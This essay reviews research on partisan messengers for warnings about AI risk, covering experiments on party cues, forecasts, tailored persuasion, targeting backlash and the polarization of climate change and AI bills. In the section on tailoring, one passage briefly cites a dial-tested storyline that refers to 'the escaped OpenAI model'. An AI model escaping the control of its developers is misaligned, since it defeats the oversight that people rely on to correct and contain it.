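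In those states, then, a Republican who defies the party's leaders on AI regulation may gain votes. That makes such messengers easier to recruit, but it also makes their warnings weaker evidence. A cynical voter could see a popular warning as a bid for votes, just as many people see AI companies' warnings as marketing.

### Religious messengers

Pope Leo's words came first in this survey, and most Americans agreed with his statements in YouGov's poll, but respondents did not see his name in either one. The results show that many Americans share his view of AI, but not that they would accept a claim because he made it.

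A religious leader might reach people whom other messengers can't. Churches have members in both parties, so a bishop can share an identity with both Republicans and Democrats. Few people would suspect a bishop of trying to sell a product, and believers may be nearly certain that he is sincere.

But sincerity isn't enough to make a forecast credible. A bishop who announces a 5% chance of catastrophe presumably got the number from somebody else, and a listener who knows this should give it no more weight than the original forecaster deserves. The bishop's moral standing doesn't help his congregation judge whether the true figure is 5% or 0.5%. He can still persuade them to pay attention to a forecast they would otherwise ignore, and he can speak with some authority about what people ought to do if it is right.

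It is also unclear how much a religious leader influences people outside the faith, or even within it. American Catholics who dislike the pope's politics may treat him as a political opponent. An experiment would need to compare Catholics with other Christians and with people of no religion within each party, which would take a very large sample.

### Party labels on an unfamiliar technology

The closest good evidence on party labels concerns solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by methods such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Like AI risk, it is a technical subject on which most people have few settled opinions. In *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) showed 2,123 American voters a series of descriptions of geoengineering. They randomly varied the source's party, whether the source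 was a researcher or a podcaster, and whether the description presented geoengineering as an addition to emissions cuts, a substitute for them or a threat to them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Rating | Source from the other party | Source from own party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' trust in the source | 3.04 | 4.07 | 1.03 |
| Republicans' support for geoengineering | 3.48 | 3.85 | 0.37 |
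| Democrats' trust in the source | 4.51 | 5.77 | 1.26 |
| Democrats' support for geoengineering | 5.54 | 5.95 | 0.41 |

Sharing a party with the messenger had about three times as much effect on people's trust as on their support. A pollster who asked only about trust would badly overestimate how much people are persuaded by a messenger from their own party. Republicans and Democrats responded almost equally, so there is no sign that Republicans are more inclined to follow their own side.

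Republicans also trusted a Republican source less than Democrats did. They trusted a source from their own party more than one from the other party, but their trust was still well below the middle of the scale. Whether the source was a researcher or a podcaster made no meaningful difference to them. Democrats trusted researchers slightly more than podcasters, by 0.28 points, but hearing from a researcher didn't make them more likely to support geoengineering.

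The experiment had no nonpartisan source, so it can't show whether people were drawn to their own side or put off by the other. If they were mostly put off by the other side, a nonpartisan messenger would do nearly as well as one from their own.

The rise in support is also hard to interpret. It is an average over all the descriptions, including the one that presented geoengineering as a threat to emissions cuts. Some people may have taken any mention of the technology by their own side as approval. If the same happened with AI, a Republican who warned about advanced AI could make some Republicans more supportive of it.

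In a study by Magistro and colleagues, Republicans' climate policy preferences barely depended on who the source was. Among Democrats, the share who wanted both geoengineering and emission cuts rose from 62% to 65% when the source was a Democrat.

### What your own party thinks

Another way to use identity is to tell people what others in their party believe. In an online experiment on nuclear power, about 1,600 Americans guessed what percentage of scientists, of their own party or of the other party supported expanding nuclear energy, then read the real figure for that group and guessed again. People who read that 65% of scientists were in favour raised their guesses by about 9 points relative to everyone else. People who read about their own party lowered theirs by about 7 points relative to the comparison group, which the researchers thought looked like backfire.

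A simpler explanation is that the figures differed between the groups. Support for nuclear power is much lower among Democrats than among scientists, with only 39% of Democrats in favour in a 2022 Gallup poll. A Democrat who guesses 50%, reads that the answer is 39% and lowers her guess has believed the message, not reacted against it.

The experiment is still a reason for caution about telling Republicans that "most Republicans worry about AI". Such a message works only if the true figure is higher than the audience had assumed, and on some questions it may not be. In YouGov's September poll, only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A Republican who had guessed 45% would learn that his party was less worried than he thought.

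In the same experiment, conservatives were less willing to accept the figure for scientists. For each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale, people raised their estimate of scientific support by about 1.2 points less. Calling the energy "atomic" instead of "nuclear" did not make people like it more.

### Party leaders and vaccines

The strongest recent evidence for matching the messenger to the audience's party comes from a vaccine experiment, *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026). Some American adults read about a new vaccine, some read misinformation about it, and others read the misinformation followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, with no significant difference between the parties. The correction reduced that belief only when it came from leaders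 of the reader's own party, and this was about equally true of Republicans and Democrats.

If that result applied to AI, a party leader's statement would reach half the country at best, and a communicator would need one leader from each side. But it may not apply, because a correction tells people that something they have just read is wrong. They then have to choose between two sources, and the party label makes that choice easy. Someone hearing an AI forecast for the first time doesn't face that choice. The correction was also meant to reassure people, and leaders who can calm their supporters may not be as good at alarming them.

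In pandemic experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues, Trump's endorsement persuaded some Republicans, but partisan endorsers often made people less willing to get vaccinated overall.

### Does disagreement from your own side change your mind?

In the 1978 experiment on river pollution, listeners with no strong opinions beforehand found a speech more persuasive when the speaker's background had led them to expect the opposite view. A recent experiment tried something similar with people who already had strong opinions.

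In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and write down their position. Each person then discussed it with an AI chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and to agree or disagree with the participant. This design separates identity from opinion, which is hard to do with human speakers because a person's party usually indicates their views.

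A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them is the closest equivalent to a Republican who warns sceptical Republicans about AI. It didn't change people's positions. Compared with people whose own-party chatbot had agreed with them, they felt about 2 points cooler towards their party and saw a gap about 5 points bigger between their own view and the party's. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, their feelings towards the party had recovered, but they still saw a gap about 4 points bigger.

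A Republican who speaks out about AI might therefore convince other Republicans that their party is divided on the subject without convincing them that the danger is real. That could still be useful, since some Republicans who already worry about AI may keep quiet because they see it as a Democratic concern.

People may be easier to persuade about AI risk than about the issues in this experiment. Kim and colleagues let people choose issues they cared about and then had them defend their position in writing, which probably made them harder to persuade. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, and voters' opinions about it shift from one interview to the next. A chatbot that calls itself a Republican is also a poor substitute for a real one, because nobody has campaigned alongside it or voted for it, and it loses nothing by disagreeing.

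### Two experiments on election forecasts

In the experiments closest to AI forecasting, people predict something and then hear from a partisan source. Two research teams ran such experiments around the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and paid participants for accurate predictions.

In the week before the 2020 election, Bauer and colleagues asked 1,005 Americans to predict unemployment and a ranking of the country's health system in September 2021, once assuming Trump won and once assuming Biden did. Participants could then read an article on the subject before revising their answers. They could spend part of a $3 budget to raise their chances of getting an article from a particular outlet.

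On average, people spent about 15% of the budget to get an article from a neutral outlet instead of the other side's media. They spent less than 3% to get one from their own side's media instead of a neutral outlet, so they were practically indifferent between those two. Academic experts had predicted 39% and 44%, respectively.

When people choose what to read, the other party's label puts them off, but their own party's label hardly attracts them. So a neutral forecaster should get almost as many readers as one from the readers' own party. The geoengineering experiment lacked this comparison. When Bauer and colleagues hid the names of the outlets, people spent half as much to avoid the other side's article, but hiding the names had no detectable effect on how far they changed their predictions after reading.

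Three months later, many of the same people played the game with coloured marbles and gave 33% more weight to guesses from their own party than to guesses from the other. If a guess by someone from the other party moved a player's belief from 50% to 60%, the same guess by someone from the player's own party would move it only slightly further, to about 63%.

*Breaking Through the Information Bubble* (Bronnikov, Tsakas and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested the effect of surprise directly. Four days before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers asked people to estimate Donald Trump's chance of winning, showed them an expert's prediction, and asked again. In one experiment, 268 people read that the polling analyst Nate Silver had a gut feeling that Trump would win. In the other, 260 people read that the historian Allan Lichtman had predicted that Kamala Harris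 would win. The researchers randomly introduced each prediction with either "according to Fox News" or "according to The New York Times".

Bronnikov and colleagues measured changes in belief in log odds, a scale on which moving from 80% to 90% is a larger change than moving from 50% to 60%. The table shows where their average changes would leave someone who started at 50%, assuming the log odds use natural logarithms.

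| Prediction | Outlet | Democrats' belief in a Trump win | Republicans' belief in a Trump win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump will win | The New York Times | 52% | 54% |
| Trump will win | Fox News | 50% | 53% |
| Trump will lose | The New York Times | 45% | 44% |
| Trump will lose | Fox News | 40% | 48% |

Democrats' expectations moved furthest when Fox News reported that Trump would lose, and Republicans' expectations moved further towards a Trump win when *The New York Times* reported that he would win. Bronnikov and colleagues conclude that surprise matters more than a source's credibility. In both cases, though, an outlet associated with the other side reported something that the readers wanted to hear. People may simply have been glad to believe good news that even their opponents admitted.

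The result in the last cell matters most for AI. A Republican who reads on Fox News that Trump will lose is getting unwelcome news from an outlet on his own side that has strong reasons not to report it. Campaigners hope for this combination, but it moved Republicans by only 2 points, which could be chance, while the *Times* moved them by 6. Bronnikov and colleagues suggest that because Republicans trust Fox, the report didn't surprise them, but by the researchers' own logic it should have been one of the most surprising.

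These results are all tentative because each cell had only about 65 people. The difference between the two outlets was never statistically significant within either party. The effect of the outlet differed significantly between the parties in the study of Lichtman's prediction, but not in the other study. Both outlets were also only reporting someone else's prediction. Fox News can report what Lichtman thinks without agreeing with him, so it gave up little by doing so.

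The other evidence for surprise is that people changed their beliefs more when their first answer was further from the prediction. Careless first answers would produce the same pattern. Someone who enters 90% when she means 70% will seem to have changed her belief by 20 points if she answers correctly the second time, whatever she read in between. Neither study had a group that answered twice without reading a prediction, which would have shown how much of the change came from careless answers.

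### Arguments that survive a party leader's opposition

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found that opposition from a party's leader did not make its supporters less receptive to persuasive messages, as they report in *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some people that the leader of their own party, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. This was a general test of a worry communicators may have about AI, that no messenger can reach Republicans while Trump says the opposite.

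The leader's position influenced people but didn't make them ignore or discount the argument (MIT Sloan, 2023). People treated the two as separate pieces of evidence and combined them, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*. The pattern was similar across issues and demographic groups. The results held when Brailey and Kelly (2024) repeated the analysis with additional checks in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*.

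Suppose an argument for slowing AI development raises Republicans' support by 4 points, and a reminder that Trump is against slowing it lowers their support by 6. Republicans who get both end up 2 points below where they started. The argument still worked as well as it would have without the reminder, since Republicans who got only the reminder would be 6 points down. A campaigner who saw only the 2-point drop might wrongly conclude that the argument had failed or even backfired.

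This weakens the case for matching, because it suggests that people can learn from an argument without someone from their own side vouching for it. But the messenger is still relevant, because a Republican leader's endorsement would presumably add to the warning's effect, just as Trump's opposition reduces it.

The experiment also presented the leaders' positions without the reasons and talking points that friendly media usually supply in real politics. A Republican who hears that Trump opposes a slowdown has usually also heard that it would let China take the lead, which provides a counterargument as well as a cue.

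Tappin and colleagues' result may not extend to a bare forecast, which contains no argument. Research by Ryan McKay and a colleague supports this caution. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that they found people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy. Encouraging people to think harder about politics had no measurable effect, so asking an audience to keep an open mind is no substitute for explaining the forecast.

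### Is it worth tailoring the message?

Campaigners who match the messenger to the audience usually tailor the message too, for example by talking to conservatives about family and faith. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) measured how much tailoring adds. In two experiments, GPT-4 tried to change Americans' minds about immigration (1,862 people) and about the role of teachers' personal views in the classroom (1,819 people). Some people read a generic argument. Others read one that GPT-4 had written for them, using what they had said about themselves at the start of the survey. Two more groups had a conversation with GPT-4, which either argued its case or asked questions to help them find their own reasons to change their minds.

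All four approaches moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average. Neither tailoring nor conversation was significantly more persuasive than the single generic message. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points, so tailoring probably added less than that.

A benefit of less than 2 points could still matter, because the whole effect of a message is only 2.5 to 4 points. Tailoring that added 1.5 points would make a generic message about 50% more persuasive, and these experiments could easily have missed a gain of that size. Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions, and some who used AI to write tailored messages found a substantial benefit.

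Argyle and colleagues tailored only the content of their messages. The messages didn't indicate the sender's party or group, so the experiments can't show what a messenger from the reader's own side would have added. They do show that an argument written for everyone can persuade people on two very divisive subjects.

Engagious's dial tests on AI fit this result. The same storyline worked with both conservatives and liberals. It began with problems people already knew about, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved on to the escaped OpenAI model and finally to future catastrophes. Engagious didn't compare it with separate conservative and liberal scripts, which might have worked even better.

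## When does matching the messenger to the audience backfire?

Matching the messenger to the audience does most of its harm among people outside that audience. In election experiments, candidates who courted one group often gained little from that group and lost support among everyone else. Matching seldom makes the intended audience less likely to believe a claim, though people can resent feeling singled out. The evidence comes from experiments on elections, health, advertising and economics, and from the history of climate change. No known study has tested any of this with an AI risk forecast.

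### Three ways to fail

Suppose a campaign group asks a conservative pastor to make a video warning Republicans that AI could cause a catastrophe. Republicans may watch it without changing their views. Or the video may backfire, either by making Republicans less worried or by persuading them but making Democrats who come across it less worried.

Experiments often can't tell these failures apart. A study that recruits only Republicans can't detect harm among Democrats. A study with no neutral messenger, like the one on geoengineering, can't separate the benefit of a matched messenger from the harm of a mismatched one. *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?* makes this criticism of matching research in general, and its two experiments with American adults showed that a mismatched message can actively reduce persuasion. If mismatches cause most of the difference, campaigners mainly need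 to avoid the wrong messenger, which is easier than finding the perfect one.

Researchers seldom find backfire in large experiments. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter gave factual corrections to more than 10,100 people on 52 issues where backfire seemed likely, and concluded that no correction triggered it. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand later found that people shifted their views towards an argument even when they knew their own party's leader disagreed with it.

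But those experiments tested facts and arguments. A politician's endorsement may contain neither and can push people away, as Trump's endorsement of a vaccine did with Democrats in 2020. The rarity of backfire is therefore more reassuring about a forecast's content than about its messenger.

### When the wrong people are listening

The clearest evidence of harm to outsiders comes from an experiment in Hersh and Schaffner's *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (2011). In October 2010, 2,500 Americans read about an invented congressional candidate called Williams, who had vowed to "work hard on behalf of" a particular group. The researchers randomly varied his party and whether the group was the middle class, religious conservatives, unions or Latinos. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

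Union members and Latinos did not favor Williams significantly more when he named their group than when he named the middle class. Only one narrow appeal clearly worked on its target. When Williams was presented as a Republican and promised to work for religious conservatives, his support rose by about 23 points among born-again Christians but fell by about 30 among everyone else. Born-again Christians made up 32% of the sample, so his overall support fell by roughly 13 points.

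*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) draws on several experiments and finds that voters outside the targeted group penalised candidates enough to cancel the candidates' gains within it.

A warning about AI might not provoke such a strong reaction. Williams was promising to favour some people, so other voters could reasonably expect to lose out. A pastor who warns his congregation about AI takes nothing from anybody else. Hersh and Schaffner also measured votes, and someone can refuse to vote for a politician while believing what he says.

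*Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reviews experiments that come closer to changing only the messenger. In one by Flores and Coppock, political advertisements in Spanish won more support from bilingual people than the same advertisements in English, but less from people who spoke only English. The English-only speakers may have disliked a candidate who courted Spanish speakers, or they may not have understood the argument. In another, by Ostfeld, white Democrats became less supportive of their own party after learning about its outreach to Latinos. A messenger chosen for one part of a party can therefore put off another part.

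### How far can a matched message spread?

Whether matching is worthwhile depends on who ends up seeing the message. Suppose a Republican politician's warning raises Republicans' belief in an AI danger by 4 points and lowers Democrats' belief by 3, while a neutral messenger raises both by 2. These numbers are invented, but they make the trade-off easy to see. If a share *s* of the politician's viewers are Democrats, the average effect of the warning is:

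4(1 − s) − 3s = 4 − 7s

| Share of viewers from the other party | Average effect of the matched messenger | Average effect of the neutral messenger |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| 20% | +2.6 | +2.0 |
| 29% | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 57% | 0.0 | +2.0 |
| 80% | −1.6 | +2.0 |

The politician does better than the neutral messenger only if fewer than about 29% of viewers are Democrats. If more than about 57% are, the warning leaves viewers less convinced on average than they were before. The share of Democrats could easily stay below 29% at a local party meeting, but probably not in the audience for a national television interview. It could go well above 57% among viewers of a clip that opponents share to mock it.

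The same calculation applies to the Republican Williams, measuring his gains and losses against the middle-class promise. His appeal to religious conservatives produced a net gain only if outsiders made up less than 43% of the people who heard it, but they made up 68% of the survey.

The 29% threshold is sensitive to the invented numbers. If the politician moved Republicans by only 2.5 points, he would beat the neutral messenger only if Democrats made up less than 9% of his viewers. That may be the more realistic case, since people in Bauer and colleagues' election experiment paid to avoid the other side's media but hardly cared whether an article came from their own side or a neutral outlet. But if Democrats simply ignored the politician, he would do better than the neutral messenger with an audience of up to 50% Democrats.

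Recruiting a Democratic politician as well would still move people less than a single neutral messenger if everyone saw both politicians. Each viewer would move 4 points towards the claim after hearing their own side's politician and 3 points back after hearing the other side's, for a net gain of 1 point, compared with 2 for the neutral messenger. The pair does better if their audiences overlap less. If everyone hears their own side's politician and a share *w* also hears the other side's, the average gain is 4 − 3*w*, which is more than 2 as long as *w* is below two-thirds. But this comparison favors the pair because it sets two messages against one. If a second neutral message worked as well as the first, the two would move everyone 4 points, and the pair could match that only if nobody heard the other side's politician.

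These sums are valid only if the two effects can be added together. That might not be true if the politicians appeared together, because viewers would see at once that the warning didn't belong to either party, and the 3-point loss might never happen. The evidence on separate messengers is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a joint appearance.

The average also doesn't show how a messenger changes the gap between the parties. If the invented effects applied to the share of each party that called AI's risks very serious in September 2026, a Republican messenger whom everyone saw would narrow the gap from 24 points to 17, and a Democratic one would widen it to 31. If the parties were equal in size, either messenger would raise the national average by half a point. Someone who cares more about keeping AI risk out of party politics than about raising concern might reasonably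 accept the Republican's small average effect.

### When the audience notices

*A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion* (Teeny, Siev and colleagues, 2021) reports that most research on matching has found that it helps, but also covers cases in which it backfired. One cause is that people realise somebody chose the message for them because of who they are.

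*Too Close for Comfort*, by Derricks and Earl, reports four experiments in which African Americans and white Americans received information about HIV or flu. The researchers told some participants that they were getting the information because of the demographic details they had given, and told others that they were getting it by chance. African Americans in the first group generally paid less attention to the information and thought worse of its source, because they felt unfairly judged. White participants showed no such reaction. The effect appeared only when the instructions linked race to the choice of information, and reminding people of their race wasn't enough to cause it.

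Derricks and Earl had found a similar backfire with advice about obesity. Heavier people, whom the advice was meant for, reported weaker intentions to eat healthily and exercise if they thought they had received it because of their size.

Republicans may not react the same way, because Derricks and Earl attribute the effect to a history of being stereotyped. But some conservative Christians feel that experts look down on them. They might well resent a pastor's warning if they learned that a technology group in California had recruited him to reach people like them.

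Research on advertising suggests that people object to demographic targeting even when it is aimed at others. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2026) reports 14 experiments with 9,399 people. Participants thought it less fair for a company to target a demographic group than to advertise to everybody, and they were less willing to support a company that targeted. They minded less if the group had a real reason to want the product, if people could choose whether to belong to the group, or if the company seemed too small to advertise more widely.

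Two of these conditions favour a small campaign group that targets Republicans, since people have more choice about their party than about their race or sex. The condition about relevance doesn't favour it, because an AI catastrophe would threaten members of both parties alike. Skin tone is a good reason to sell different people different plasters, but a special messenger for Republicans may look like manipulation.

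People who target messages seem to be poor judges of how audiences will react. Derricks and Earl surveyed 79 medical practitioners, who generally expected targeted information to hold patients' attention and build their trust. Shaddy and colleagues asked 164 business students about demographic targeting, and they didn't think it was unfair. A campaigner's confidence that Republicans will welcome a Republican messenger is therefore weak evidence that they will.

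Matching is safer if the audience can't see it. Druckman describes a study that tested 26 messages, then showed people whichever one had worked best on others like them. None of the messages had to mention the reader's identity. In one part of the study, matching was about 70% more persuasive than showing everybody the single best message, though in another it had no advantage. A campaigner can't hide a matched messenger this way, because the messenger's name and affiliation are supposed to persuade people.

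### Branding a messenger as biased

Opponents can also make a neutral messenger look partisan. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT in an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each person held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change their mind in a three-round conversation.

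Before the conversation, one group read nothing. Another read that AI systems can be biased, but not in which direction. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last group read the same warning along with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

Among people who saw no warning, the conversation lowered agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale. The text warning of bias against their party reduced this effect by 23%, and the version about Altman reduced it by 28% (95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief completely was 34.4% with no warning and 22.1% with the version about Altman.

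The general warning about bias made almost no difference. People evidently cared less about whether ChatGPT was biased than about whom it was biased against. A forecasting panel might therefore lose little credibility by admitting that its members may have biases, but an opponent who says they are mostly Democrats could seriously damage its credibility among Republicans.

Everything participants read about Altman was true. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Anyone with a long enough public record can be attacked this way from both sides. The attack worked about equally well on both parties, although Republicans were more likely to suspect ChatGPT of bias against them to begin with.

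The warnings weakened the effect of ChatGPT's arguments but didn't reverse it. If the neutral messenger in the example above suffered the same 28% cut with the hostile party, they would still move that party by about 1.4 points, down from 2. In an audience split equally between the parties, their average effect would be 1.7 points, more than three times the matched messenger's. So opponents' attacks on neutral messengers aren't a good reason to switch to partisan ones, who are labeled partisan from the start.

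AI forecasts may be more vulnerable to attacks on their source than ChatGPT was. People who read the warning about Altman wrote longer and more argumentative replies, but they showed little sign of dismissing what ChatGPT said. ChatGPT could also answer their objections, which isn't possible when people just read a percentage in a headline. The experiment measured belief right after a single warning, whereas a real campaign against a forecaster might last months. Such attacks can also reduce trust in others. People who read the warning trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less, just as Trump supporters who read about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden lost some trust in scientists as a whole.

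### How climate change became a party issue

Partisan messengers may also do harm gradually, by teaching people over many years that a claim belongs to one party. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that this happened to climate change. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. Merkley and Stecula think many were reacting against Democrats, whereas the usual explanation is that they listened to sceptics on their own side.

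One study combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage. Messages from party politicians, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in climate scepticism, including among Republicans. Because polls and news coverage can't establish cause, the researchers also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans, which they think supports the explanation that these messages influenced scepticism.

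The historical evidence could also mean that Republicans were responding to opposition from industry and conservative groups, rather than to Democrats themselves. Democratic politicians presumably talked most about climate change when they were trying to pass laws about it, which is also when those groups had most reason to fight back. A prominent Democratic campaign could have set off the reaction in either case, but the remedy would be different. Quieter Democrats would have helped if Republicans were reacting against them, but if Republicans were following their own side, only different Republican messengers would have helped.

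Party leaders can't shape opinion on every subject. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' doubts about climate change depended heavily on how much political news they took in, while their doubts about evolution were unrelated to it. Evolution conflicts with religious beliefs that many people learn as children, so they can form a view of it without politicians. Few people grow up with a view on advanced AI, which makes it more like climate change.

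Individual news stories probably do little to polarize an issue. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy. This is consistent with issues becoming partisan over decades, but it suggests that one badly chosen messenger is unlikely to make AI risk partisan.

### What makes an AI bill partisan?

*How new issues become polarized* follows AI bills that became law in three states between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four things that can make AI a party issue: how supporters define the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older political argument it gets attached to.

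| Bill | Main subject of debate | Who spoke | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, software for bail decisions | Transparency, after sponsors dropped a ban on biased software | Bail industry in favour | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Notice and consent | No witnesses in House committee | Both parties |
| Illinois 2021, AI in hiring | Reporting applicants' race | | Some Republicans opposed |
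| Colorado 2021, AI in insurance | Racial discrimination | Insurers against, civil rights and consumer groups in favour | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several risks, in schools and policing | Six academics in favour, two industry witnesses against | Both parties |

The Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. Its supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased, and opponents replied that the bias was only theoretical. The Republican sponsor then argued that, whatever people thought about bias, the public should be able to see inside the "black box". That argument won unanimous support, although the facts about the software had barely changed.

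The two Colorado bills are the most relevant to the choice of messenger. No academics testified on the insurance bill, and the parties split completely. A year later, academics were the largest group of witnesses on the facial recognition bill, and some of the Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted in favour. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether the academics were the reason. The second bill also covered schools, which made the debate less about policing, and the facial recognition industry was new to lobbying.

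A survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 gives some support for using academics as messengers. Republicans considered private companies much more important to listen to on AI than Democrats did, but on ethical and social questions about AI, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven sources of advice. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and those interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply.

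The legislators also agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. Social and ethical risks concerned 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, but 67% of Democrats and only 38% of Republicans favoured formal government regulation. The public was divided in the same way in early 2026.

### Could partisan messengers do this to AI risk?

Matching the messenger to the audience could backfire because most voters have no firm opinion about AI and the parties have already begun to diverge on it. DiGiuseppe and Robison list signs that AI products are becoming partisan too. Trump has issued an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, AI companies and their executives are giving more to political campaigns, and some left-wing organisers are urging people to give up ChatGPT.

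It is less obvious why a Democrat's warning would make a Republican *less* worried. By Bayes' theorem, it should do so only if he thinks Democrats warn more often when a danger isn't real than when it is, which few people can believe. More plausibly, he suspects that admitting the danger means accepting the Democrats' solution. Druckman cites an experiment by Campbell and Kay in which Republicans were more certain that humans cause climate change after reading about profits from green technology than after reading about regulation.

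If people reject a forecast because they dislike the policies it suggests, a partisan messenger does harm mainly by reminding them of the party's policies. A Democratic senator who forecasts a catastrophe will make many Republicans think of regulation, even if the senator never mentions it.

An experiment on a related question was due to finish in November 2026, so results may be available soon. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026) describes the plan, which was to have people reflect on their economic group, their cultural group or neither before asking for their views on AI policy. The experiment doesn't vary who delivers a message, and with at most 800 participants, it can reliably detect only large differences in how the groups respond, of about half a standard deviation.

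Forecasters have limited control over how partisan AI risk becomes. Politicians will talk about AI whether or not a campaigner recruits them, and Trump's opposition to a slowdown has already given Republicans a party position to follow or reject. One more partisan messenger adds little to this division, but a large campaign fronted by one party's politicians could deepen it considerably and hurt messengers who had nothing to do with the campaign. If Republicans come to see AI risk as a Democratic cause, they may also see a forecasting panel that publishes a high risk estimate as Democratic.
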